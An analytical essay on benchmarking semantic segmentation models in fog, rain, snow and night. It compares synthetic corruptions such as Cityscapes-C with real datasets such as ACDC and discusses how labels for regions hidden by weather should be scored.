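Simulated fog may also preserve detail that real fog destroys. This too is a derivation from the formula. Every photograph contains random sensor noise n, so the clear image is really R + n. The simulation multiplies both parts by t:

simulated: I = R · t + L · (1 − t) + n · t

In real fog, the light has already passed through the fog when the camera adds its noise:

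real: I = R · t + L · (1 − t) + n

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 gray levels in both cases. The table shows what happens to the pedestrian's coat at β = 0.02.

| Distance | Contrast | Noise in simulated fog | Noise in real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 18 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 100 m | 7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 200 m | 0.9 | 0.04 | 2 |

Before rounding to whole gray levels, the contrast in the simulated image is 25 times the noise at every distance, as in the clear image, so only the rounding destroys information. In real fog, the contrast falls from 9 times the noise at 50 m to half the noise at 200 m.

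At 200 m, an evenly colored coat and wall are still one level apart after rounding in about 92 percent of cases, and equal in the rest. A person can't see a difference of one level, but a network can in principle use it. In real fog, a network would have to average over many pixels to separate the coat from the noise, which works only for large objects.

An image-processing program could also reverse the simulated fog if it knew L and t. This would multiply the rounding error by 1/t, from at most half a level to about 4 levels at 100 m and 27 at 200 m. The coat's original contrast of 50 levels would be easy to see at 100 m and might still be visible at 200 m. Real dehazing methods have to estimate L and t, and are less successful. Sakaridis and colleagues showed people foggy images with a visibility of 300 m alongside the results of three dehazing methods, and asked which were easier to interpret.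 In direct comparisons, people preferred the unprocessed foggy image to each method's result.

One experiment by Sakaridis and colleagues fits the idea that networks use detail people can't see. They trained a separate network on each of five fog densities and tested it on all of them. Each network's score stayed high and fairly stable up to the density it was trained on, then fell in denser fog. The network trained on the densest fog therefore kept a fairly stable score even when visibility was only 50 m. But it may also have guessed distant regions from their position, and the score doesn't show how well it did beyond 50 m. Repeating the test with realistic noise added after the fog would help separate the two explanations.

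Hahner and colleagues found that networks trained on the two densest simulated fogs sometimes scored lower on real fog than a network trained only on clear images. The networks may have learned to rely on faint detail that real cameras lose. A mismatch between the simulated and real fog densities could also explain the result.

If the derivation is right, a network could classify some regions of a simulated image that a person cannot make out, and a mask based on human vision would mark those regions as invalid. A high score there would be weak evidence of how well the network performs in real fog, because the network would be using information that a real camera would not have recorded.

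### Rain, 3D effects and night

Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) add rain to Cityscapes and two other datasets in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*. They render distant drops as a haze that thickens with distance and use a physical simulation to place nearby drops as streaks. At 200 mm of rain per hour, the haze alone reduces visibility to roughly 275 m. They note that it can hide distant objects, but they don't describe any change to the labels. In this rain, the segmentation network ESPNet lost 85 percent of its clear-weather score and fell from the top three of six networks to last place. Hidden objects probably explain only part of the loss, because the researchers say the rain's effect on the images may look minimal. The physical simulation leaves out wet roads and reflections, so it doesn't test all the ways rain can impair segmentation.

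*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduces 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or full geometry of a scene. Its fog follows the formula above, with severities adjusted so that the images change as much on average as under the standard fog corruption. For low light, it darkens the image and then adds noise, the same order as in a real camera. Fourteen of the corruptions keep the original viewpoint, so the true depth and surface directions used for scoring remain the same. For corruptions that change the view, the program renders new images, with labels from a 3D model of the scene. When one object blocks another, it also computes which parts of the blocked object are hidden, so researchers can plot a model's IoU against the hidden share. This record resembles an invalid mask, but it covers only objects hidden by other objects, not by fog.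 Kar and colleagues applied the full set mainly to indoor images, though they show that a network's depth estimates are good enough to add some of the effects to ordinary photographs.

For night, Sakaridis and colleagues used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images from one style to another without matching pairs. They translated the Cityscapes training images into twilight and night versions and copied the labels. They say that the results contain unrealistic artifacts, and used them only for training, together with real unlabeled images. For testing, they used real night photographs, including those in Dark Zurich. Image translation provides no transmittance map from which to derive an invalid mask. It can also change the content as well as the lighting, so a copied label can be wrong even where the image is clear. For example, when Tremblay and colleagues used CycleGAN to make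 streets look wet, it put the reflection of a pole in the middle of a road where there was no pole.

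## Whether synthetic scores predict scores in real weather

Synthetic tests can help a developer who has no photographs of fog or snow choose the model that would handle such weather best. They are useful if the models that score highest on synthetic images also score highest on real ones, even if some labels no longer match what is visible in the synthetic images. Researchers check this by scoring many models on both kinds of images and computing the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

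### The 2025 comparison

Agnihotri and colleagues took models trained only on Cityscapes and scored them on Cityscapes-C at severity 3 and on ACDC. The models cover 26 combinations of architecture and backbone. Twelve use older convolutional backbones (ResNet or UNet), and 14 use newer ones from the SegFormer, Swin and InternImage families.

The first column of numbers in the table comes from their paper, and the other two are calculated from it. The interval is the 95 percent confidence interval for 26 independent models. The last column gives the chance that the synthetic test ranks two randomly chosen models correctly, assuming normally distributed scores. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

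| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Interval | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| snow | snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| frost | fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| fog | fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| brightness | night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the six sizes of SegFormer are not independent models. Even so, the data for fog and for brightness are each compatible with there being no relationship.

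Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones "for relative analysis", meaning for comparing models. They add that researchers therefore don't need to photograph such conditions. But they write that the corruptions are not reliable for every condition, and that synthetic fog and brightness miss much of what happens in real fog and at night. They tested only one severity, and they note that ACDC leaves out many conditions a car may meet.

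The data support the conclusion much better for average performance than for single conditions. Someone choosing a model for a foggy region would learn little from scores on the fog corruption, which put two models in the right order only about three times in five.

The overall result also holds for two measures other than mIoU. The correlations were between 0.782 and 0.858 for accuracy averaged over classes, and between 0.688 and 0.767 for accuracy over all pixels. A model's lowest score across the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean score did, although the lowest score may come from noise or blur rather than weather.

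*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* repeats the comparison with ACDC, using only its Cityscapes-trained models. It refers to Agnihotri and colleagues for the details, so it is hardly independent confirmation. It also compares results on Cityscapes and ADE20K, with models trained separately on each. Their clean scores agreed closely across the two datasets, but their lowest scores under corruption agreed only weakly. A model's rank under synthetic corruption therefore depends partly on the dataset used to train and test it.

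### Clean accuracy as another explanation

Scores on two tests can correlate because some models are better at segmentation in general. Such models would do well on clear images, corrupted images and real fog, even if the corruption had nothing in common with fog. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report controlling for accuracy on clear images.

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) measured how well several tests predicted the mIoU of 40 Cityscapes-trained models on ACDC's foggy images.

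| Test images | Correlation with ACDC fog |
|---|---|
| clear Cityscapes images | 0.78 |
| with the fog corruption | 0.70 |
| with fog from the Foggy Cityscapes simulator | 0.82 |
| generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 |
| generated by SDXL, a larger version | 0.89 |

The fog corruption predicted real fog no better than the clear images did, and perhaps worse. With 40 models, the 95 percent interval around 0.70 is 0.50 to 0.83, so the order of the first four rows is uncertain. But every developer already has the clean score, so a synthetic test is useful only if it predicts more than that score does, and the fog corruption shows no sign of doing so.

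A partial correlation measures what a synthetic test adds. It is the correlation that remains between the synthetic score s and the real score r after removing what the clean score c predicts of each:

partial correlation = (r_sr − r_sc · r_rc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_rc²))

Here r_sr is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, r_rc between real and clean scores, and r_sc between synthetic and clean scores. For fog, r_rc is 0.78. If r_sc is 0.9, an invented value, the partial correlation is about 0 for the fog corruption, 0.43 for the fog simulator and 0.69 for SDXL. Under this assumption, clean accuracy can fully explain the fog corruption's correlation of 0.70 with real scores, but not SDXL's 0.89.

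Accuracy on clear images predicts real-weather scores less well in harsher conditions. For night scenes, Loiseau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between scores on generated and real images, more than twice the correlation between scores on clear images and real night images. Scores on their generated images also predicted scores in real snow much better than scores on clear images did. The correlation of 0.867 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for snow may therefore partly reflect robustness, but confirming this would require their own data.

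Loiseau and colleagues made their images by training Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw a street scene that matches a Cityscapes label map, then adding words such as "in fog" to the text prompt. The labels are still inherited, but the software draws the whole image to fit them instead of editing a photograph. They acknowledge that this assumes the weather leaves the labels unchanged, which is questionable for snow. They suggest that future work handle ambiguous pixels as ACDC does.

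### The choice of models

For the fog corruption, the two groups found very different correlations with scores on foggy images from the same dataset, 0.349 and 0.70. One possible reason is that they tested different models. Loiseau and colleagues included many small, fast networks, while Agnihotri and colleagues included more recent ones such as Mask2Former and InternImage.

A mixture of old and new models can produce a high correlation by itself. Imagine two equally large groups of models, with no relationship between synthetic and real scores within either group. The newer group scores higher on both tests by d standard deviations, measured within a group. The correlation over all models is then

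r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

For d = 3.5 the correlation is 0.75, close to the 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues report as their main result. The synthetic test would correctly rank the newer group higher, but it couldn't help anyone choose between two models from the same group. Their set contains 12 older and 14 newer backbones, so reporting the correlation within each group would show how much of the 0.759 comes from the difference between the groups.

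A test can also rank models fairly well by mIoU but be a weak guide to how well they find particular classes, such as pedestrians. For fog, Loiseau and colleagues' generated images gave a correlation of 0.83 for trucks and 0.73 for cars, but only 0.56 for people, 0.33 for poles, 0.27 for riders and 0.03 for walls. Distance may play a part, since fog hides small objects first, but ACDC's foggy scenes may also have too few riders for a stable score, and the generator may draw thin objects badly.

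### Whether the images need to look real

Frost predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did (0.680 versus 0.349). Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect models in moderately similar ways. Another possibility is that frost separates strong models from weak ones in general, while the fog corruption is too mild or too uniform to do so. The difference is uncertain because the two intervals overlap and, with 15 corruptions, one could match by chance.

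The snow result also suggests that a synthetic test can predict scores in real weather without looking realistic. Agnihotri and colleagues remark that synthetic snow looks different from real snow to people, yet it had the highest correlation.

Loiseau and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure resemblance. FID compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike.

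| Images | FID to ACDC fog | FID to ACDC snow |
|---|---|---|
| clear Cityscapes images | 184.8 | 194.8 |
| with the matching corruption | 191.1 | 210.7 |
| with fog from the simulator | 182.8 | – |
| generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 163.3 | 164.5 |

By FID, the snow corruption makes Cityscapes images less like ACDC's snowy images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced images closer to real fog than the simulator did, but model scores on the simulator's images correlated more strongly with scores on real images (0.82 against 0.77). FID is a rough measure here because differences in street layout between the two datasets also affect it. Neither FID nor a person's impression can replace a direct comparison of model scores.

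### A good ranking does not give the size of the drop

Multiplying all synthetic scores by two, or adding 20 points to each, would not change their correlation with real-weather scores. A synthetic test can therefore rank models perfectly even if its scores are far from the ones those models get in real weather.

Scores for DeepLabv3+ give an idea of how large the error can be. Its Xception-71 version scored 64.1 percent in Kamann and Rother's synthetic fog and 18.8 percent in their synthetic snow. On ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues measured 45.7 percent in fog and 42.0 percent in snow for a DeepLabv3+ model trained on Cityscapes. The versions of the network may differ, and the synthetic scores are averages over severities, so the comparison is rough. The synthetic score was about 18 points higher than the real one in fog and 23 points lower in snow. A reader with only the synthetic scores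 would have concluded that snow is a far worse problem than fog, although the two real scores differ by less than 4 points.

A developer could correct for this by fitting a line that converts synthetic scores into real ones. With a correlation of 0.759, the typical error of such a prediction would be 65 percent of the standard deviation of the models' real scores. If that standard deviation were 8 points on ACDC, the typical error would be about 5 points. Fitting the line also requires labeled real images, which the synthetic test was supposed to make unnecessary.

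A high correlation between synthetic and real scores doesn't imply a high correlation between the drops from clean scores. In Kamann and Rother's synthetic snow, for example, Xception-71 scored higher than MobileNet-V2 but lost more points. Testing whether synthetic corruption predicts robustness, meaning how much performance a model keeps, would require correlating the synthetic and real drops, or the synthetic and real ratios of degraded to clean scores.

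### Models trained for bad weather

The correlations above come from models trained only on clear Cityscapes images. They may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of synthetic weather that the test uses, because its synthetic score can rise without a matching gain in real weather.

A 2021 result from ACDC illustrates the risk. Sakaridis and colleagues tested RefineNet and several versions of it adapted to fog or night. The table shows their mIoU in percent.

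| Adapted with | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (clear Cityscapes only) | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 45.6 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 41.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes-DBF and real fog from Foggy Zurich | 51.2 | 32.0 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| real images from Nighttime Driving | 50.7 | 32.7 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| real images from Dark Zurich | 52.4 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 53.8 |

Training on simulated fog had improved scores on both simulated fog and the real photographs of Foggy Driving, but RefineNet's score on ACDC's real fog fell by 0.8 points. A drop this small may be chance, but a developer who relied on the simulated images would have expected a clear gain. The version also trained on real foggy images gained 4.8 points, but it used a different type of simulated fog, so the real images may not account for the whole gain.

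The two versions adapted to night scored 50.7 and 52.4 percent in fog, about as well as the best version adapted to fog. Adapting to real images in bad light seems to have helped in other conditions too, which fits the earlier evidence that the synthetic condition doesn't have to match the real one closely.

Training on real bad weather can also reverse the ranking of architectures. Sakaridis and colleagues compared four networks on ACDC after training them on Cityscapes and again after training them on ACDC.

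| Network | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 43.7 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 41.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| HRNet | 35.3 | 75.0 |

HRNet moves from last place to first, and only two of the six pairs of networks keep their order. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes, where it scored 80.4 percent. When they trained it on both Cityscapes and ACDC, it scored 81.2 percent on Cityscapes and 74.8 percent on ACDC, which supports their explanation. A developer who intends to train on bad weather could therefore choose the wrong architecture by testing Cityscapes-trained models, whether the test images are synthetic or real. All these scores date from 2021 and don't show how well current segmentation models perform.

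### Newer models and their confidence

Large-scale pretraining has since changed which models do well. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that tested models on ACDC and on four altered versions of Cityscapes. The alterations were raindrops on the lens, light flares, inserted objects, and random backgrounds in place of road and sidewalk. In one track, entrants could train for segmentation only on Cityscapes but could start from a network pretrained on other images.

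The best entries started from DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a very large collection of unlabeled images. The smallest DINOv2 network averaged 66.5 percent mIoU over the five sets, while a network of the same size and design pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1K collection averaged 44.9 percent. The largest DINOv2 networks averaged about 78 percent. These averages mix real and synthetic images, so they aren't ACDC scores, but they show that pretraining can matter more than the details of the architecture. Neither correlation study lists a DINOv2 model, so their results may not carry over to such models.

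Ranking models by mIoU also fails to predict which has the most useful confidence estimates. A DINOv2 network with a Mask2Former decoder (the part that turns features into a segmentation map) had the highest mIoU, 78.2 percent, and a calibration error of 5.0 percent. With a simple linear decoder, the same network scored 77.6 percent, but its calibration error was only 1.8 percent. A synthetic test that reports only mIoU would rank the first model higher, though the second may be the better choice for a system that must abstain when it is uncertain.

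However, synthetic images can help calibrate a network's confidence. Loiseau and colleagues used their generated images for temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant before softmax to raise or lower its confidence. They chose the constants on generated images and measured the calibration error on real ones. The error fell for 90 percent of the 40 models at night, 92.5 percent in fog, 95 percent in snow and all of them in rain. Choosing the constants on real images worked better still, while using clear-weather Cityscapes images worked noticeably worse.

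### Hidden pixels in both tests

ACDC's standard mIoU counts every labeled pixel, including those annotators marked as invalid. Agnihotri and colleagues report this score and don't mention the invalid masks. Both tests in their comparison therefore seem to include pixels that a person couldn't recognize.

These pixels could raise or lower the correlation. A model that is good at predicting hidden regions from context, for example by labeling the top of a dark image as sky, scores higher in both tests without being any better at segmenting what is visible. This raises the correlation. But the fog corruption, unlike real fog, doesn't depend on distance. If models differ in how well they predict what lies behind real fog, their ACDC scores will vary for a reason that the synthetic test doesn't capture, and the correlation will fall.

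The effect on ACDC as a whole is probably modest. About 8 percent of its labeled pixels are invalid, so a 20-percentage-point difference in two models' accuracy on these pixels would add only 1.6 points to the difference over all pixels. The effect on mIoU could be larger, because rare classes count as much as common ones and may have more invalid pixels. It could also be larger at night, where oracle confidence raised the scores most.

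Vu and colleagues computed segmentation scores only on valid pixels, for both ACDC and the synthetic sets. They report varying degrees of correlation between the sets, using measures that combine accuracy with confidence. But none of their synthetic sets imitates fog, night or snow, so the competition's results can't show how well scores on synthetic versions of these conditions predict scores in the real ones.

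A direct test could use the 2,006 training and validation images of ACDC, whose annotations are public, as long as none of the models had trained on them. It would need four measurements for each condition:

1. The IoU of each model on valid and on labeled invalid pixels of the real images, computed separately.
2. The same two scores on the synthetic images, which first need an invalid mask, either from annotators or, for simulated fog, from the transmittance map.
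3. Each model's score on clear images, to remove the effect of clean accuracy.
4. The drop from the clear to the degraded images on valid pixels, so that the test covers robustness as well as rank.

If synthetic and real-weather scores stayed highly correlated on valid pixels after controlling for clean accuracy, the synthetic test would be measuring how well models use what is still visible. If the correlation fell sharply, much of the agreement would have come from general model quality or from guesses about hidden regions. The models should come from many families, and results should be reported within each family as well as overall, because developers usually have to choose between models of similar age and quality.

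## What a robustness score should hold a model responsible for

If fog completely hides a pedestrian and a model labels her pixels "road", a robustness score can count this as an error or leave it out. It can also give credit to a model that abstains there. The right choice depends on what could be inferred from the model's input, and on whether the score is meant to measure the model's performance or the car's safety.

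### The case against inherited labels

The argument against inherited labels has three premises:

1. A model's score should depend only on what the model could have worked out from its input.
2. Fog, frost or noise can remove the information needed to work out a pixel's class.
3. An inherited label stays the same when this happens, so the scoring still counts any other answer as an error.

If all three hold, the score mixes information lost from the image with weaknesses of the model. For a class without false positives, the mixture is

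IoU = (1 − h) · v + h · g

Here h is the share of the class's pixels that the weather hides, v is the share of visible pixels the model labels correctly, and g is the same share for hidden pixels. An IoU of 0.72 can come from a model that labels 72 percent of the pixels correctly when the weather hides nothing (h = 0, v = 0.72). It can also come from a model that labels 90 percent of the visible pixels correctly but gets every hidden pixel wrong when a fifth of the class is hidden (h = 0.2, v = 0.9, g = 0). In the second case, better recognition of visible pixels could add at most 8 points, and the developer might gain more by adding a lidar.

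The third premise is true by definition, and the calculations for fog and frost confirm the second for at least some pixels. The calculations don't establish how common such pixels are in Cityscapes-C, so the argument shows that the score is a mixture but not how large the hidden part is.

The first premise is a choice about what to measure. It suits a developer comparing networks, because no network can recover information that the image lacks, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to decide whether a car may drive in fog at all.

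An image can contain evidence for a label even where it doesn't show the object. A gray patch with road on all sides is almost certainly road, but the gray far end of a street might be road, a building or a person. A fair standard would require the model's confidence to match this evidence, rather than making it abstain wherever the pixels are blank.

### Whether comparisons between models survive

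A defender of inherited labels can reply that all models are tested on the same images, so if fog hides a fifth of the "person" pixels from one model, it hides them from every other model too. All the scores would be too low, but the better model would still score higher.

The difference between the scores of two models A and B is

(1 − h)(v_A − v_B) + h(g_A − g_B)

If both models do equally well on hidden pixels, the second term is zero and the reply is correct. The ranking then depends only on the visible pixels, although the gap between their scores shrinks. Sakaridis and colleagues' Dark Zurich results offer some support, since three models ranked in the same order under IoU and UIoU. But GCMA led the next model by about 10 points of mIoU, so the treatment of hidden pixels was unlikely to change which model came first.

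The reply fails if one model is better at guessing. In an invented example, model A labels 85 percent of the visible pixels correctly and guesses 60 percent of the hidden ones correctly, while model B gets 88 percent of the visible pixels right but only 30 percent of the hidden ones.

| Hidden share of the class | IoU of A | IoU of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.850 | 0.880 |
| 8%, as in ACDC overall | 0.830 | 0.834 |
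| 21%, as in Dark Zurich's test set | 0.798 | 0.758 |

Model A scores higher than Model B once the weather hides more than about 9 percent of the class, even though B recognizes more of what is visible.

A model can predict road from where road usually appears, like Cordts and colleagues' predictor, which reached 80 percent IoU on roads without using the image. It can also infer road from context, for example by filling in a gap between two visible pieces of road. IoU cannot distinguish either method from recognizing the road itself. In one snowy ACDC image, the annotator left a region at the lower right blank and labeled it "road" only after seeing the clear view. A network that labels the region "road" may have detected a faint texture, used the surrounding road, or learned that the bottom of a picture usually shows road.

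Using context is a useful skill for driving software, for example to infer that a road continues behind a cloud of spray. Assuming that a scene contains what it usually does is less reliable, because it fails when something unusual is there, such as a pedestrian lying on the road. Neither means that the model is better at recognizing what is visible in bad weather. Scoring invalid pixels separately would help measure how much existing models gain from guessing.

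### The case for inherited labels

The argument for inherited labels is that a car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not its camera could have seen her. On this view, a test of whether the car is safe in fog should count a pedestrian hidden by the fog as missed, as inherited labels do.

Leaving hidden pixels out of the score can also make fog look harmless. Suppose 80 percent of the "person" pixels in a set of clear images show nearby people and the rest show distant people. A model labels 95 percent of the nearby pixels and 60 percent of the distant ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is 88 percent. Dense fog then hides all the distant people and lowers the model's accuracy on nearby people to 93 percent. Its accuracy on valid pixels rises from 88 to 93 percent, although it now labels fewer pixels correctly at both distances.

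Simulated fog even has an advantage over real fog for counting such misses. Annotators can label only the people they find in a real foggy photograph, but a simulated image keeps the outline of everyone labeled in the clear original.

But even with inherited labels, mIoU is a poor measure of danger. Within a class, it gives a pixel of a pedestrian 150 m away as much weight as a pixel of one stepping off the curb. *What Does Really Count* (2023) proposes a version of IoU that weights pixels by their relevance, including physical attributes that reflect imminent risk. The paper starts from the premise that an automated vehicle must above all detect vulnerable road users reliably.

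The safety argument shows that the hidden pedestrian matters, but it does not show that "person" is the only useful answer. A car can also slow down if its vision system reports that it cannot tell what is ahead.

| Model's answer at the hidden pedestrian | Ordinary IoU | UIoU | What the car can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | correct | correct | brake or steer around her |
| "invalid" | not available | correct | slow down until it sees more |
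| "road", with high confidence | error | error | drive on |

Ordinary IoU scores a low-confidence "road" prediction the same as a high-confidence one. A score meant to reflect safety should separate confident errors from pixels the model marks as uncertain, as UIoU does. But UIoU gives the same credit for "invalid" as for "person", even though a car can respond better when it has located the pedestrian than when it has only detected that its view is blocked.

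Letting a model abstain when it is uncertain is useful only if its confidence estimates are reliable. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* tests this with DINOv2, Mask2Former and SegFormer on street scenes from Lisbon. It filters out uncertain predictions and applies conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold to keep the expected error below a chosen limit. The results indicate that both methods work less well when the data distribution shifts. A threshold chosen using clear-weather images may therefore fail in fog, so developers need to test it there.

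It also matters whether the score is for the network or the whole car. Brödermann and colleagues trained one version of Mask2Former on camera images alone and another with lidar, radar and event camera data as well. The additional sensors raised panoptic quality from 39.4 to 49.7 percent at night and from 46.5 to 50.3 percent in fog. Some of the gain may come from regions that the camera also showed clearly, but the car could still obtain information that its camera did not provide. It is fair not to penalize a camera-only network for missing what the camera cannot show, but the manufacturer is still responsible for installing only a camera.

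### Real photographs do not solve the problem by themselves

Both synthetic and real benchmarks can penalize models for hidden pixels. The standard mIoU that Sakaridis and colleagues report for ACDC counts labeled invalid pixels, so a model that predicts "sky" where darkness hides a building loses points, just as it would with an inherited label.

What matters is therefore whether the score uses a mask.

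| Images | Scores that ignore hidden regions' special status | Scores that use a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Real | mIoU on ACDC | AUIoU on ACDC; IoU on valid pixels only |
| Synthetic | mIoU on Cityscapes-C or Foggy Cityscapes | the same two scores, once someone has made a mask |

Researchers who report only the standard mIoU on ACDC get no benefit from its masks. Researchers using a synthetic benchmark with a good mask, by contrast, could stop penalizing models for what the software has hidden.

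The two mIoU scores still differ in which hidden things they include. The hidden things scored on ACDC are mostly those that a reference image or video can reveal, such as buildings and roads. Cityscapes-C also scores every labeled person and car that the corruption has covered. Inherited labels make the test harder for models, but they also cover road users more completely.

When ACDC appeared, Sakaridis and colleagues compared eight datasets of real driving scenes in adverse conditions, and only Dark Zurich and ACDC had invalid-region masks. The others left doubtful regions out, except BDD100K, which had unreliable labels there. Leaving these regions out avoids penalizing models unfairly, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether a model is confidently wrong in them.

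### Human judgement as the standard

Because a network may recognize more than the annotator could, an invalid mask can excuse it from a task it could perform.

UIoU doesn't penalize a network for doing better than a person, but it gives no extra credit for it either. In the earlier example, a class has 70 valid and 30 invalid pixels, and a network labels 63 of the valid ones correctly. If that network also labels 24 of the invalid pixels correctly from faint contrast and mislabels the other 6, its UIoU is 0.87. A second network that does equally well on the valid pixels and abstains on all 30 invalid ones gets 0.93. The first network could reach 0.93 by abstaining on the 6 pixels it gets wrong, but it could not score higher than that on the invalid pixels.

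This follows from UIoU's purpose of rewarding confidence that matches human judgement. UIoU does not measure how much information a network extracts beyond what a human can.

Other standards have their own problems. A benchmark could treat a pixel as recognizable if at least one existing network labels it reliably, but the mask would then change with every new network and include pixels whose labels were inferred from context. Researchers could instead calculate from contrast and noise whether any observer could separate an object from its background. This is feasible for simulated fog, where they have the clear original, but they lack the necessary measurements for real photographs.

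Human judgement at least gives a fixed record, and the two-annotator check on Dark Zurich shows that people largely agree on it. It is also a demanding standard, because studies of image classification have found that people still handle many corruptions better than networks do. It works best as a minimum requirement that a model recognize whatever a careful person can recognize in the same image. Where a person can't recognize something, the benchmark should record what the model does without assuming that the task is impossible.

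Annotators could also make the mask fairer by looking at an enhanced version of the camera image before using any other aid, and recording what it revealed. The benchmark could then separate pixels that are hard to see on a display from pixels that annotators can label only with lidar or another picture. If an object becomes obvious when the camera image is brightened, missing it should count against a network that receives that image.

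### Experimental control and realism

The strongest practical argument for synthetic tests is that they change only one thing. If a model recognizes a car in the clear image but not in the foggy one, the simulated fog caused the failure. Researchers can also increase the fog step by step to find the density at which the model stops recognizing the car. Agnihotri and colleagues describe synthetic corruptions as a scalable, controlled way to test models.

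Real pairs are matched much less closely. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues matched the adverse and clear recordings by GPS, so paired images have approximately the same viewpoint but different traffic. They mounted the camera in front of the windshield at night and in clear conditions, and behind it in fog, rain and snow. Comparing a snowy image with its clear counterpart therefore captures the effect of the windshield as well as the snow.

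When Sakaridis and colleagues trained GCMA on Dark Zurich, they had to account for differences in traffic between drives. GCMA uses the model's output on a daytime image to correct its output on the matching darker image. If either output contains a car or person that the other doesn't support, it gives the daytime output less weight, because the object may have been there on only one of the drives. A benchmark that compared the two scores directly would need a similar precaution.

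Comparisons between weather conditions have the same difficulty. On ACDC, DeepLabv3+ had an IoU of 53.5 percent for people in fog and 78.2 percent in snow, with a separate model trained for each condition. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog lowers the contrast of distant people, who already cover few pixels. This is plausible, but ACDC does not pair foggy streets with the same streets in snow, so the people in the foggy images may simply have been farther away.

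ACDC also offers little information about gradual changes. It includes only the parts of the recordings where the condition was intense, and each recording contains only one condition. This makes the benchmark difficult, but a score on it is not an average over ordinary bad weather and doesn't show how performance changes as light fog thickens.

Real images include effects nobody thought to simulate, such as glare on wet roads, snow covering the curb, and a camera's response to low light. A controlled experiment with simulated fog can measure how the simulation affects a model, but it can't show that real fog has the same effect.

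Real datasets also cover few places and cameras. Dark Zurich comes from one city, and ACDC and MUSES come from Switzerland. Sakaridis and colleagues see this as an advantage because Swiss streets resemble the mostly German streets of Cityscapes, so a drop in score from Cityscapes to ACDC mainly reflects the conditions. But the score may not apply elsewhere. When Brödermann and colleagues tested this, a Mask2Former model trained on ACDC scored 76.3 percent mIoU on ACDC but 66.9 percent on MUSES, about 10 points below a version trained on MUSES. Both datasets show bad weather in the same country and use the same classes, so the 10-point gap must come from differences in cameras, routes, mixtures of conditions or labels.

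Extending real tests to more countries and cameras is expensive when each image takes 3.3 to 4.6 hours to annotate. Software can add fog to any labeled street image, wherever it was taken. Masking the invalid regions in these images should take less time than full annotation, because the classes are already known and the annotator only has to mark what she can't recognize. One sensible approach is to use synthetic images to find which factors matter and where a model begins to fail, and a smaller set of real images to check that the findings hold outside the simulation.

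### How the BRAVO challenge combines real and synthetic images

The BRAVO challenge, whose 2024 results Vu and colleagues published, attracted nearly 100 submissions. The table shows what the challenge scored on each set of images. The altered Cityscapes images come from the validation set.

| Set | Images | Segmentation scored on valid pixels | Detection of invalid pixels scored |
|---|---|---|---|
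| ACDC | real fog, night, rain and snow | yes | no |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | real scenes with unfamiliar objects | no | yes |
| Inserted objects | 656 altered Cityscapes images | yes | yes |
| Raindrops on the lens | 500 altered Cityscapes images | yes | no |
| Light flares | 308 altered Cityscapes images | yes | no |
| Random backgrounds | 329 altered Cityscapes images | yes | no |

Vu and colleagues define valid pixels as those without extreme uncertainty, and give the brightest parts of a flare as an example of what they exclude. The original Cityscapes label there may be "car", but it isn't scored if the flare has washed out the car. The flare images thus show that a benchmark can keep inherited labels where they are still useful and drop them where the software has removed the visual evidence for them. They don't mention fog or darkness in the definition, so it is unclear whether ACDC's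 own invalid masks determine which of its pixels count.

"Invalid" has a broader meaning in BRAVO than in ACDC, because it also covers pixels that show an object outside the training classes. The challenge uses only these pixels to test whether a model can detect what it cannot label reliably, and a model does well if its confidence is lower on them than elsewhere. This tests the response to unfamiliar objects, not to missing information. If fog hides a street, the score is the same whether the model abstains or confidently predicts a road there.

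The BRAVO index, which determines the ranking, is the harmonic mean of a semantic score and a detection score, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The semantic score summarizes mIoU and five measures of how well confidence matches correctness, and the detection score summarizes how well a model detects unfamiliar objects. HMSA, an existing network that one team submitted for comparison, had a semantic score of 70.6 but a detection score of 24.2, so its index was 36.0. The winning entry had nearly the same semantic score, 69.8, but a detection score of 88.1 and an index of 77.9.

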